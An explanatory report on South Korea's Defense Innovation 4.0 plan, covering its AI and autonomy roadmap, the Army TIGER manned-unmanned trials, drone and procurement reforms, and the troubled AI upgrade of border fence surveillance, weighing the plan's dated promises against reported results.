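# South Korea's plan for an AI-based military: Defense Innovation 4.0

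## What the plan promised, and by when

Defense Innovation 4.0 is a plan to reform the South Korean armed forces so that they need fewer soldiers, with artificial intelligence (AI), drones and robots doing part of the work. The Ministry of National Defense began developing it in 2022 and announced the finished version, called the "basic plan", in March 2023.

The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and South Korea still drafts its men. Service usually starts at around 20 and lasts 18 months in the Army and Marine Corps, and a few months longer in the Navy and Air Force. Some men fail the medical exam or serve in civilian posts, and women join only as volunteers. The number of men who turn 20 each year therefore limits how many conscripts the military can draft.

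South Korea's Ministry of National Defense forecast in *국방혁신 4.0*, its 2022 concept paper for Defense Innovation 4.0, that the number of 20-year-old men would fall from 290,000 in 2021 to 244,000 in 2030, 227,000 in 2035 and 135,000 in 2040. Under the existing draft rules, it expected a standing force (all active-duty personnel) of 350,000 to 365,000 in 2040. The standing force in 2022 was 500,000, including 365,000 in the Army, according to the ministry's Defense White Paper, *2022 국방백서* (2023).

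A rough calculation reproduces the forecast. If all 135,000 men served a year and a half, they would fill about 200,000 places at any one time. The officers and sergeants of 2022, about 40% of the force, add another 200,000, and exemptions reduce the total. The age group shrinks by 155,000 between 2021 and 2040, and 92,000 of that loss comes after 2035, when the ministry expected the real shortage to begin.

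Besides manpower, the ministry's reasons for the plan included North Korea's growing nuclear and missile arsenal and the AI and drones that the United States and other military powers were already bringing into their forces.

### The fourth plan

The "4.0" refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for AI, robotics, big data and similar technology. It also marks the plan as the fourth attempt at a major overhaul of the armed forces. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense dates the earlier attempts to 1988, 1998 and 2006 in its English pages on the plan, *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*.

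The 1988 plan was part of President Roh Tae-woo's drive for the "Koreanization of Korean Defense". Sharma, a writer for the Indian think tank ORF, recounts that it slowed under Roh's successor. Kim Dae-jung's government followed it with a five-year plan and a reform committee. In 2006 the reformers secured the National Defense Reform Act and a target of reaching a standing force of 500,000 by 2020, which the military met in 2022.

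In the White Paper, the ministry criticized the last phase of that reform, Defense Reform 2.0, which President Moon Jae-in's government had run from 2017. The ministry wrote that it had cut troops and units before the new weapons arrived and had made too little use of advanced technology. This criticism deserves some caution, because the ministry was serving a new president and judging his predecessor's work. But the Army did lose 118,000 soldiers between 2017 and 2022, while the reorganization and equipment meant to make up for them were due only in the late 2020s.

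### From Moon's proposals to the basic plan

Much of the plan predates the name Defense Innovation 4.0. In July 2021 Moon's defense minister and the service chiefs agreed on five priorities for a high-tech military, including early acquisition of AI-based unmanned combat systems, as the military reporter Yang Nak-gyu wrote in *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems... Gradual Organizational Restructuring*. They also moved responsibility for quickly fielding AI, drones and robots to the ministry's reform office. The Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, traces manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed units fight as one formation with drones or robots, to the same period and the same worry about the population in the 2040s.

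Yoon Suk-yeol became president in May 2022, and his government made Defense Innovation 4.0 number 103 on its list of 120 national tasks. That July, according to Yang's *Establishment of Military Forces Equipped with Manned and Unmanned Systems*, Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop briefed him on a three-stage schedule for military AI, pilot units in each service, and a Defense AI Center due by 2024. The concept paper came next, followed by the February 2023 White Paper with the full list of tasks. A Korea National Defense University study of manned-unmanned forces, *인공지능 기반 유･무인 복합전투체계” 전력발전 방향* (Baek and Bae, 2023), dates the announcement of the basic plan to March.

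South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so a plan that runs to 2040 has to outlast several of them. The Asan Institute thought this one could because Moon's ministry had begun similar reforms. Herald Business reported that the government of Lee Jae-myung, in office since June 2025, has presented its own reform vision, also centered on AI.

### Five areas, sixteen tasks

The ministry reorganized the plan between the concept paper and the basic plan. In the concept paper, research and weapons procurement came first, and the forces for countering North Korean missiles were one item in the fifth area. In the basic plan, those forces made up the whole first area, and procurement came last. The ministry also dropped the "science and technology base" area, which had contained much of the groundwork for AI, and turned part of its content into task 15.

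| Area of the basic plan | Tasks | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles | 1. Readiness of the three-axis system; 2. Its capabilities; 3. A strategic command | Decision aids and unmanned strike, within task 2 |
| Strategy and operating concepts | 4. Military strategy; 5. Technology-based operating concepts | Concepts for manned-unmanned teams |
| AI-based core forces | 6. Manned-unmanned teaming; 7. Space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum; 8. Joint all-domain command and control | The weapons and the command network themselves |
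| Force structure and training | 9. Force structure; 10. Simulators and modern training grounds; 11. Reserves; 12. Specialists | Units designed around AI-based teams; AI courses |
| Research and procurement | 13. Research open to civilian partners; 14. Faster procurement; 15. Foundations for AI; 16. Reorganization | Data, computing power, rules and the Defense AI Center |

Task 8, joint all-domain command and control, is a planned network to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services so that the military can detect, decide and strike faster than its opponent.

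The three-axis system competes with AI for the top of the list. Yang's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop* describes its three parts: a "Kill Chain" for striking North Korean missiles when a launch looks imminent, a missile defense for those already in the air, and a retaliation force aimed at the North's command. The hardware includes reconnaissance satellites, radars, interceptors, rocket launchers and transport aircraft. In August 2022 the minister wanted budget priority for the three-axis system and for manned-unmanned teaming. The ministry's English pages do list an "intelligent" version with AI-based decisions and unmanned strike, but most of this equipment would make sense without any AI. A new interceptor therefore counts as progress under Defense Innovation 4.0 but is almost no evidence that the military has become AI-based.

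### The AI roadmap and the teaming stages

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense set out its schedule for AI in a 2022 policy plan, *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획* (an action plan for six defense priorities). AI was to enter surveillance first, then combat, then command, taking over one more mental task at each step. The ministry called these tasks kinds of "intelligence". Recognition means picking an object, such as a person near a fence, out of sensor data. Judgment means working out what the object is doing and whether it is a threat. Decision means choosing what to do about it.

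The same policy plan says that manned-unmanned teaming would advance in step with the AI stages. Teaming has its own sequence, though, which appears among the ministry's English pages without dates:

| Stage | AI roadmap | Intelligence required | Systems named | Teaming sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial autonomy, by 2023 | Recognition | Software that merges images from several sources; AI-assisted guarding of the coast and the general outposts | Mainly remote control |
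| 2 | Semi-autonomy, by 2027 | Recognition and judgment | Unmanned combat vehicles, unmanned surface vessels and other teaming systems | Trials of semi-autonomy |
| 3 | Full autonomy, from 2028 | Recognition, judgment and decision | Decision support for commanders; an AI-based "hyper-connected" combat system | Wider semi-autonomy, then full autonomy |

The general outposts (GOP) are the line of guard posts and fences just south of the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two Koreas.

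The last column corrects the wording on the English page, which has "Remote control center", "Automation pilot" and "Semi-automation expansion and Full automation realization". The Korean terms in the White Paper translate as remote-control, semi-autonomous and autonomous types, so "automation" should be "autonomy". "Center" is probably also a mistake, because the Korean word *jungsim* can mean "center" or "centered on", and nothing in the White Paper's account of teaming suggests that stage 1 was a building. The ministry also wrote in the White Paper that it had chosen the pilot units to help the move from remote control to semi-autonomy, which fits the reading of stage 2 as a trial. Elsewhere on the English pages, a "complex" combat system means a combined one, a "security system" at the GOP means a system for guard duty, and "3K Defense" means the three-axis system.

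Both schemes have machines doing more and people steering less over time, but they differ on timing. In the AI roadmap, unmanned vehicles and vessels belong to stage 2 and should be semi-autonomous by 2027. In the teaming sequence, stage 2 is only a trial, and semi-autonomy spreads through the services in stage 3. A handful of semi-autonomous vehicles in one brigade at the end of 2027 would therefore fit the teaming sequence but arguably fall short of the AI roadmap.

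The term "full autonomy" is even looser. In the AI roadmap it applies to command systems, but one of the two systems named is for decision support, which leaves the decision with a commander. In the teaming sequence it applies to the vehicles and drones themselves. 2028 is a start date with no end date, so it is hard to say what would count as late.

The White Paper did not clarify this. In it, the ministry reprinted the AI roadmap with the same systems but without the dates, and renamed the stages remote control, semi-autonomous and autonomous, the terms it used for unmanned weapons. "Remote control" is an odd label for image-merging software, because nobody steers it.

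The ministry set three horizons for the plan as a whole: short-term to 2027, mid-term to 2032 and long-term to 2040. The 2027 horizon coincides with the end of stage 2 of the AI roadmap. The other two don't match any AI stage, and the English pages don't tie the teaming stages to the horizons either. According to the White Paper, tasks due within ten years were to get concrete implementation plans, with pilot units and combat experiments to test them. For anything later, the ministry offered concepts and a policy direction, to be updated over time. That later period includes the years after 2035, when the manpower problem is at its worst.

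Baek and Bae give reasons to doubt that vehicles and drones could be fully autonomous from 2028. Writing in late 2023, they expected operators to stay directly involved for the next five years and to supervise the machines for the ten after that. Missions without an operator would follow only from about 2038. They were more optimistic about command software, which they thought could analyze warning signs and recommend courses of action some time between 2028 and 2038. They also warned that development plans for some unmanned systems did not identify a source of data for training the AI. South Korea was also starting from a modest base, with defense technology at 79% of the American level in 2021, compared with 78% in 2008, according to the ministry's long-range science and technology plan, *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획 2023-2037* (2023).

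Baek and Bae also reproduce the ministry's four-step scale of autonomy. On the first step, a person steers the machine directly. On the second, the person chooses the route and settings, and the machine follows a program. On the third, the person assigns, plans and supervises the mission, while the machine analyzes information and acts once the person approves. On the fourth, "full autonomy," the machine plans its own tasks, but a person still assigns the mission and supervises when necessary.

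### The promises that can be checked

The plan's largest promise is that manned-unmanned forces will "resolve the problem of manpower shortage", which the ministry's English pages list among the expected effects. Neither those pages nor the White Paper give a figure for how many soldiers the machines should replace. The 2006 reform had a target of 500,000 troops, but Task 9 of the basic plan commits the ministry only to estimate the size of the future standing force. Without a figure, the military could field every planned system and still be unable to show that it had resolved the shortage.

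Most of the smaller, more easily tested promises below come from the ministry's 2022 policy plan; the date for the Defense AI Center comes from the July briefing. In 2021, the Army had already set dates for its own modernization program, Army TIGER. It planned to finish combat experiments by 2023 and then run trials with two battalion-sized units in wheeled armored vehicles, according to Asia Economy's *Combat Systems Integrated with Advanced Technologies*. The whole Army would follow in 2040 at the earliest, according to Daum News' *Military unveils plans for AI-powered, agile Army*.

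| Date | Promise |
|---|---|
| By 2023 | AI that merges surveillance images and helps guard the GOP and the coast |
| By 2023 | A test site for military and civilian drones and robots, in trial operation |
| By 2023 | End of the Army TIGER combat experiments |
| By 2024 | A Defense AI Center under a civilian head |
| 2024 | A shared AI platform (30 billion won) and a faster military broadband network (1 trillion won) |
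| 2024 and 2025 | Army TIGER trials with two battalion-sized units |
| By 2027 | Semi-autonomous combat vehicles, surface vessels and other teaming systems |
| By about 2027 | Some 1,000 AI specialists, trained over five years |
| From 2028 | AI decision support for commanders and a "hyper-connected" combat system |
| 2040 at the earliest | Army TIGER across the whole Army |

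## Manned-unmanned units: Army TIGER and the other services' trials

The Army TIGER program is older than Defense Innovation 4.0. Gen. Kim Kyu-ha, the Army chief of staff, dates its launch to 2018 (Johnson, 2026, *ROK Army highlights transformation and allied collaboration during LANPAC 2026*). The Army presented it as TIGER 4.0 at a Seoul arms fair in October 2019. The trade publisher GBP, in *ROKA Unveils Korea Army Tiger 4.0* (2019), spelled out the acronym as "Transformative Innovation of Ground forces Enhanced by the 4th industrial Revolution technology".

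Under the plan, infantry would ride in wheeled armored vehicles, each with a power supply for drones and a gun that the crew fires by remote control. "Dronebots", the Army's word for drones and robots, would scout and attack. Each soldier would wear the Warrior Platform, a set of personal gear that includes infrared identification devices, magnifying sights and target pointers. A network would connect all of this, and AI would pick out targets from the sensor data and recommend how to strike each one.

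In 2019 the Army planned to test this with two infantry battalions between 2023 and 2025. By late 2021, before Defense Innovation 4.0 existed, the start had slipped to 2024, according to Asia Economy.

### The demonstration brigade

In June 2022 the Army formed the Army TIGER Demonstration Brigade inside the 25th Infantry Division in Yangju, north of Seoul, to work out how to organize a combat brigade around AI and unmanned systems and what tactics it should use. According to Grevatt's *RoK Army sets up 'Army Tiger Demonstration Brigade' to lead AI integration*, the Army planned to begin combat trials in 2024, have an operational brigade in 2025, and gradually convert all combat brigades by 2040. The ministry made the plan conditional on the trials succeeding.

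The brigade trained with its new equipment in a joint drill with a US Stryker unit, which also fights from wheeled armored vehicles, in Paju near the North Korean border, according to Kajal's *South Korean army showcases future fighting force*. The South Koreans brought K808 wheeled vehicles, anti-tank missiles, reconnaissance drones and the Warrior Platform. In March 2025 the brigade's parent division used manned-unmanned systems in another exercise with US troops to practice eliminating weapons of mass destruction, according to Asia Economy's *'Utilization of Manned and Unmanned Integrated Combat Systems' ROK-US Joint WMD Elimination*.

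It is hard to tell whether the trials succeeded, because there seems to be no public account of what they measured or how the brigade compared with an ordinary one. There also seems to be no announcement that the brigade became operational in 2025.

In July 2026 the Army began testing manned-unmanned teaming in a single squad, and it plans to test a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028. The return to a squad is some indirect evidence that the two battalions did not prove the concept in 2024 and 2025. But the Army may be testing something new rather than repeating a failed trial, because the original concept centered on wheeled vehicles with drones in support, whereas the 2026 squad has robots as members. The battalion trial of the current concept is due three years after the brigade was supposed to be ready, which leaves 12 years to extend manned-unmanned teaming to the whole force by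 the Army's unchanged target of 2040.

### TIGER+ and the new pilot units

By 2026 the Army had expanded the program and renamed it TIGER+. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) reports that in January the Army launched an "integrated uncrewed combat unit" with six elements covering drones, counter-drone operations, robots, cyber and electromagnetic activities, networks, and support.

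The mixed squad followed on July 29 at the 11th Maneuver Division in Hongcheon (Oh, 2026, *육군, 유무인복합분대 실증부대 출범*). It combines soldiers with drones, legged robots and unmanned vehicles. The machines enter dangerous ground first, while the soldiers concentrate on surveillance, reconnaissance and command, according to Seoul Shinmun's photo report *유무인복합분대 실증부대* (2026). In August the Army opened a third unit in Icheon, for drone and robot tactics. It eventually wants 14 types of pilot unit.

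The Army has also changed how it develops new equipment and concepts. Under what it calls "Transformation in Contact", working units try them out during development, and the Army refines them as it learns. It also plans to collect data from operations and use it to train AI at a center in Pangyo. This would partly fix the lack of training data that Baek and Bae warned about in 2023.

The 2022 plan allowed conversion only after a successful trial. A drawback of continuous refinement is that it has no obvious point at which the Army would have to conclude that the idea doesn't work.

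### The Yangpyeong exercise

On October 14, 2026 the Army showed TIGER+ to reporters at its training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. The exercise had three phases.

The first was drone and counter-drone warfare. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the Army flew 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types. Some carried multispectral cameras, which record several bands of light, and others detected radio signals. When a drone found an enemy position, an AI system recommended weapons, the battalion commander made the decision, and a 120-millimeter mortar fired. Three drones carrying grenades then attacked a simulated group of troops. Against incoming drones, the Army used a jammer, interceptor drones, an armored vehicle's gun and the Cheongwang laser. Bahk described one drone catching fire and falling. *South Korean lasers down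 three drones in Army demo, Hanwha says* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Hanwha Systems, the laser's maker, said lasers shot down three target drones in an Army demonstration, presumably the same one.

In the second phase, "integrated uncrewed combat", unmanned vehicles and legged robots advanced ahead of the infantry under cover of smoke laid by drones. The aim was to get through a drone "kill zone", an area where enemy drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. In the third phase, unmanned reconnaissance vehicles and combat engineering vehicles went through the minefield and other obstacles, followed by tanks and infantry. Soldiers still left their vehicles and fought through the last position on foot. Transport drones and unmanned vehicles brought ammunition and other supplies to the captured positions.

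This demonstration is decent evidence that the systems exist and can work together, since drone video reached a battalion command post and an AI recommendation reached a commander who could act on it. It is weak evidence of how they would perform in combat. The Army chose the ground and the order of events, and presumably knew where the targets were. The enemy was simulated, and neither Bahk nor The Straits Times mentions anyone trying to jam the Army's own drones or reports how many systems failed in rehearsal. Of the 85 systems the Army showed, some were prototypes and others were still in testing, so the total is a poor guide to what an ordinary unit has.

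The plan is supposed to save manpower, but if every drone needs its own operator, sending a drone instead of a soldier protects the soldier without reducing the headcount. Maj. Gen. Lee Kyung-jin, who heads the policy office at Army headquarters, wants one person to run several machines instead, Bahk reported. One group of drones in the exercise flew from a single ground station, but Army leaders still listed operator shortages and system integration among the problems to solve.

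The Army chief was also cautious. On September 21, a North Korean land mine injured three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Kim later told the top US commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in instead of people, but acknowledged gaps in the technology. A robot that strays off course is a greater risk there than at Yangpyeong because it could cross the line between the two Koreas and set off an incident. The two commanders agreed on thorough testing first, and the Army is considering doing some of it on digital copies of the terrain.

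### The Navy, Air Force and Marine trials

Yang reported that the ministry also assigned trials to the other services in July 2022. The Navy's 5th Fleet would test mine clearance, the Air Force's 20th Fighter Wing would test combined operations of piloted aircraft and stealth drones, and the Marine Corps' 1st Division would test landing vehicles working with obstacle-clearing robots.

Mine clearance is a natural first use for manned-unmanned units because the work is slow and dangerous and the mines mostly stay in place. In August 2026 Hanwha Systems demonstrated the complete sequence at the naval base in Busan (Choi 2026, *무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나*). A program based on a large language model planned the search. An unmanned boat and an underwater vehicle then looked for mines, and a detection system analyzed their data to mark the places to clear. A larger unmanned boat and a crewed minesweeper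 cleared the mines. Satellite links connected the unmanned craft.

The Air Force's task has moved more slowly. In the autumn of 2026 the manufacturer Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) flew an FA-50 light fighter in formation with its AAP jet drone for the first time. The details come from a Chinese military newspaper, in an article by Liu (2026), *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形*. The flight lasted about 20 minutes, at around 360 kilometers per hour, with the aircraft 9 to 30 meters apart. It completed the first of three steps:

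1. A piloted aircraft and a drone fly in formation.
2. The pilot commands the drone from the air. KAI scheduled a flight for December 2026 and wants to fly groups of four or more drones within three years after that.
3. The technology moves to the two-seat version of the KF-21, South Korea's new fighter, together with a stealthier drone called LOWUS.

Korean Air and the state's Agency for Defense Development are building LOWUS, which should begin its own teaming flights around 2027. As of mid-November, a fighter and a drone had flown side by side, but the pilot had not yet commanded the drone, as teaming requires.

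The Marines have shown the least progress and do not appear to have reported a trial of landing vehicles with obstacle-clearing robots. *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진* (Choi, 2026) reports that Hanwha Aerospace lists the Marines' landing vehicle among the equipment to which it will apply teaming technology, which suggests that the work has yet to be done.

The Navy and Air Force demonstrations were company events. Hanwha Systems paid for the larger unmanned boat, and KAI for the AAP. The demonstrations are evidence that South Korean industry can build these machines, but only weak evidence that the two pilot units have learned to use them.

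### What is on order

The most solid result on land is an order for the Arion-SMET, a four-wheeled unmanned vehicle from Hanwha Aerospace. The state arms-buying agency signed a mass-production contract on September 4, 2026, and deliveries to Army and Marine infantry units start in 2027, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield*. A few days before the contract, Choi (2026), in *땅·하늘·바다에도*, wrote that the vehicle would enter service in 2028. Both dates can be right if units need time with the first vehicles before putting them into service.

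The Arion-SMET carries about 450 kilograms, reaches 60 kilometers per hour and has a remotely controlled machine gun. It can follow a soldier or drive itself to a preset destination. Its AI detects and tracks targets, but an operator has to decide to fire. Its driving appears to be at step two or three on the ministry's four-step scale of autonomy. A first batch in 2027 would let the ministry say that it had semi-autonomous vehicles by the date in its AI roadmap, although these vehicles would mainly carry supplies and scout for infantry.

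The research firm GlobalData sees the purchase more as a response to falling recruitment than to a gap in technology (Singsit, 2026, *South Korea UGV push more manpower move than tech gap fix*). That motive is plausible, but soldiers still have to load the vehicle, supervise it and fire its gun, even though it spares them from carrying loads and being the first into danger.

| System | State in late 2026 | Next date |
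|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and strike drones | In service | More than 20,000 extra low-cost drones by 2030 |
| Training drones | Purchase of about 11,000 under way | About 60,000 by 2029 |
| Arion-SMET unmanned vehicle | On order | First deliveries in 2027 |
| Legged robots | On trial in the mixed squad | None announced |
| K-LUCAS long-range attack drone | Planned, with a simplified development process | In service before 2030 |
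| 30-ton unmanned combat boat | Company prototype, first launched in June 2026 | None announced |
| AAP jet drone | Company prototype, flying since October 2025 | Second teaming flight in December 2026 |
| LOWUS stealthy drone | In development | Teaming flights around 2027 |
| Larger unmanned ground vehicles, up to the 30-ton class | Planned by Hanwha | 2030 |
| Teaming tank | In development | Early to mid-2030s |

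Hyundai Rotem, which built the Army's K2 tank, is developing a tank for manned-unmanned teaming. It should carry its own drones and control unmanned vehicles, legged robots and unmanned tanks. The company expects development in the early to mid-2030s (Kim, 2026, *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*).

The K9A2 howitzer, a less futuristic project in Kim's article, may reduce the need for soldiers sooner. It loads its own ammunition and needs a crew of three or fewer, and Hanwha expects to finish developing it in 2026. A version that could eventually operate without a crew is due in the mid-2030s. According to Choi, Hanwha aims for its unmanned ground vehicles to carry out fully autonomous missions in 2035, seven years after the "full autonomy" stage of the ministry's roadmap begins.

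### The drone command

The military created its Drone Operations Command in 2023 and dissolved it in 2026. The command controlled most of the strike drones, while the services flew most of the surveillance drones. On June 26, 2026, the ministry announced that the strike drones would go to the services too. According to *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (Bahk, 2026), a new Defense Drone Headquarters would develop concepts, support purchases and work with industry, but would not command any combat units. The headquarters opened on November 2. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now coordinate drone operations across the services.

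The ministry cited Ukraine's experience, where dedicated units flew the drones at first and ordinary brigades and battalions took them over as the war went on. It also found that the command duplicated the services' work. Seoul Shinmun's *계엄 명분 '평양 무인기' 드작사 해체* (2026) tied the command to drone flights over Pyongyang, which it called a pretext for the martial law that President Yoon declared in December 2024. This political history probably made the command easier to abolish, but the military case for spreading drones across ordinary units doesn't depend on it.

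The organization's staff fell from about 280 to 100, according to Liu, though an official told reporters that its mission was "changing, not shrinking". At the same time, the ministry wants all 500,000 service members to learn to fly drones, and it plans to have 110,000 drones across the services by 2029, as TechNews 科技新報's *韓國國防部擬訓練 50 萬「無人機戰士」，因應北韓威脅* (2026) reported. That is about one drone for every four or five service members, and more than half of the drones are for training.

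### Data links, jamming and slow procurement

Thousands of drones operated by ordinary squads need radio frequencies and airspace, which are limited. Liu warned that giving squads control raises the risk of collisions and friendly fire, and that the military may not have enough instructors to train half a million people. A Chinese military newspaper has reasons to play up South Korean weaknesses, but South Koreans in the field make related points. At the forum Kim covered, a KAI vice president said his company already had the aircraft and the remaining work was on the technology to connect them.

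The Army's response is a "digital backbone", a common network for drones, robots, sensors and command software that starts with small units and expands to larger ones. It should help more with integration than with jamming, because the network still needs working radio links.

With more autonomy, an Arion-SMET could perhaps finish its route after losing its link, but nobody could confirm its target. Park Mae-hun, who runs Hanwha Aerospace's teaming research center, told Bahk that an AI recommendation based on video is not enough to open fire without human verification. That requirement makes the weapon depend on the link. The military can accept machines that stop shooting under jamming, invest heavily in links that resist it, or relax the verification requirement. It has not said publicly which it would choose.

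Park also argued that the equipment is of little use unless the military changes how it operates, and called for more combat experiments and rapid demonstrations. The new pilot units are a reasonable response to that.

The ministry largely agrees with critics who say procurement is too slow. The first deliveries of the Arion-SMET will come 11 years after its development began in 2016. Hanwha and Hyundai Rotem were already competing for the order in April 2024 (Arthur, 2024, *South Korean military paves way for robotic vehicles in its ranks*), and the contract came more than two years later. A ministry official told Bahk that the current system is too rigid for technology that changes within weeks. The ministry wants a separate law that would let it field equipment first and upgrade it afterward. The drone headquarters plans to approve products in advance so that units can buy them quickly.

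Faster buying has its own risks. In August 2026 a South Korean loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, fell into the sea after takeoff from the amphibious ship Marado. According to Liu, this happened on two launches in a row. Fielding first and fixing later works well for a cheap training drone, but the military would want to find that kind of fault in an armed drone before thousands of them reach its squads. The preference for South Korean parts could also slow procurement, since Liu reports that domestic industry supplies relatively few of the flight controllers, batteries, motors and communication modules that drones need.

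## AI for border surveillance, command and decisions

The AI roadmap's first stage was border surveillance, scheduled for 2023. It looked like the easiest stage because cameras and sensors already lined the front, and the AI only had to recognize what they picked up. At the end of 2026, most of the front still lacks AI surveillance.

### The fence and its false alarms

The Army guards about 250 kilometers of fence along the general outposts. According to *An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), the Army decided to add electronic surveillance in 2005, after a South Korean civilian crossed to the North and a North Korean soldier crossed to the South. A pilot system and the first full version both failed the military's tests, so the present equipment was installed only in 2015 and 2016.

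The system has three parts. Cameras watch the fence and the ground around it. A mesh of optical fiber on the fence detects cutting or climbing. A control room receives the signals, shows where an alarm went off, and warns neighboring units and headquarters.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar* that the cameras detect movement by comparing successive images, but this works so poorly that the soldier on duty has to check each alert by eye. Birds and strong wind also set off alarms. In early 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted a false alarm every four and a half minutes at the average company outpost, or about 320 a day, as Yang reported in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*. The Joint Chiefs wanted to replace the system and so had a reason to look for faults, but it also had 2,749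 malfunctions and errors in the five years to August 2020. Commanders and staff officers surveyed in 2020 still considered the system effective and thought it saved manpower, although Kim and colleagues questioned how the survey measured this.

AI could further reduce the number of soldiers needed. If software filtered out alerts caused by deer and wind and reported only people, a few soldiers could watch a much longer stretch of fence. Ahn Gyu-back, then defense minister, set a goal of cutting the GOP guard force from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040, according to Song (2026), *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. AI would detect anything unusual and mobile troops would respond, so soldiers would no longer have to stand watch along the whole fence.

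### What a trial in fog and rain found

The military began trying out a radar-based AI system in one front-line division under a 2021 fast-track purchase program. When the radar detects a moving object up to 500 meters away, a controller points an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at it. The cameras zoom in, and an image-recognition program labels the object as a person or an animal. The label appears on a screen in the operations center. The older cameras scan set areas or stay fixed on one spot, without radar to direct them to moving objects.

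In clear weather, the system detected and identified more than 90% of people in four of five kinds of movement and 86.3% in the fifth, crawling in daylight. Those trials did not cover bad weather, but this part of the front has fog on nine or ten days in an average month and on more than half the days in summer. Lee and colleagues at the Korea Military Academy therefore tested the system on a test road with artificial fog and rain. A man in combat uniform ran, walked, stooped, squatted and crawled in a total of 21 attempts.

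| Conditions | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog, visibility about 30 m | 100% out to 200 m | 100% at 150 m, 0% at 200 m |
| Natural fog, visibility 60–70 m | 100% out to 120 m | 100% at 100 m, 33% at 120 m |
| Rain, 10 mm an hour | 100% out to 170 m | 100% at 130 m, 33% at 150 m |
| Rain, 20 mm an hour | 100% out to 100 m | 95% at 60 m, 62% at 100 m |
| Rain, 30 mm an hour | 100% out to 80 m | 100% at 40 m, 33% at 50 m |

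The ordinary camera detected nobody at any of these distances. At 100 meters in natural fog, the thermal camera detected the man every time with the radar on and a quarter of the time with it off.

The study is good evidence for adding radar, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the soldier at the screen. In heavy rain the radar still detected something moving 80 meters away, but no camera could show what it was, so the software had nothing to classify. The researchers also didn't test whether the AI can tell people from animals in such weather, which is the most important test for manpower. They said the AI would first need training on data from the site. Novacos, the company that presented the clear-weather results, helped pay for the study.

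### The record since 2023

By the end of 2023, the military was testing AI at the border. There had been earlier experiments too. Dominguez and Cazalet's *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems* described plans for six-month trials of an AI video and audio system and of a camera robot that runs along a rail.

The first regular installation was about a year late. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the state arms-buying agency, hired the security company S-1 to add AI image analysis and better thermal cameras in the 22nd Division, on the east coast. S-1 finished the work at the division's outposts and coastal units in December 2024, according to Defensemirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025). DAPA had said that thermal and short-wave infrared imaging would keep the system working in any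 weather, according to Lee Ho-jeong's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. The academy's results for thermal cameras in rain suggest that claim was optimistic.

The Army is also developing its own software. In September 2025 a GOP battalion of the 5th Division was testing a model from the Army AI Center. The Army called it significantly more effective than previous methods but gave no figures, according to Asia Economy's *Army Chief of Staff Visits 5th Division Spearhead Unit*.

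Both projects are small beside the main upgrade, a 465 billion won program to replace nearly all of the old system. In 2023, it was scheduled to run from 2023 to 2026. It still has no contractor, according to Jeon (2026) in *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’*. All three companies field-tested in 2025 failed. DAPA advertised the contract again in March 2026 and tested two companies' systems, but both gave too many false alarms.

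The limit was an average of five false alarms a month for each 500 meters of the detection system, or about 80 a day over 250 kilometers of fence. It covers only alarms caused by malfunctions. DAPA classes alarms caused by animals, wind and rain separately, as "unnecessary alarms", because the sensors did register something real. A company could have passed with a system that raised the alarm for every deer, which is the problem AI was supposed to solve. Passing would not have shown that the Army could manage with fewer guards. The tests also ran only from June to November, so nobody has checked the equipment in a winter at the front.

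DAPA is reportedly considering whether the requirements are too strict. When companies failed the tests for the original system, the military loosened its performance requirements considerably, Yang wrote, and ended up with the equipment it now wants to replace.

On November 16, 2026, the National Assembly's defense committee cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5.1 billion. The committee told DAPA to rewrite the requirements to match real conditions at the front before trying again. The cut still had to go through the budget committee, with a final vote due on December 2. Jeon reported an expected delay of at least a year.

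### Fewer guards, with or without the upgrade

South Korea's military is going ahead with the reorganization that depends on this technology. In June 2026 Ahn called for moving surveillance of the outposts, the coast and the rivers to AI, Herald Business reported. The Army followed in October with a plan for units that only guard the GOP, a job that brigades of the front-line divisions now take turns doing. The first two "GOP security groups" will start on October 1, 2027, and larger brigades will follow if they work well, according to Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*. The other combat units would then have more time to train.

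The first groups will belong to the 5th and 22nd Divisions, the two that already have some AI. Starting there is sensible, and dedicated guards may learn the equipment better than rotating brigades. But the new groups will almost certainly begin work before the main upgrade reaches them.

Coastal surveillance also has a problem with old radars. In 2021, more than 100 of the roughly 140 coastal surveillance radars were past their service life, as Yang reported in *STX Engine Challenges Coastal Surveillance Radar Procurement Project*. Better image analysis does little to help a coastal unit if its radar fails to detect a boat.

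DAPA has ordered an "AI sentry" from the company Intellivix for 6.2 billion won. It is meant to detect people and vehicles at 500 meters in snow, rain and fog and help guards judge what they see, according to Edaily's *“500m 밖도 잡는다”…인텔리빅스, 방사청 62억원 수주 ‘AI 경계병’ 개발* (2026). This is a demanding goal, since the thermal camera's range never exceeded 150 meters in fog or rain in the academy's tests.

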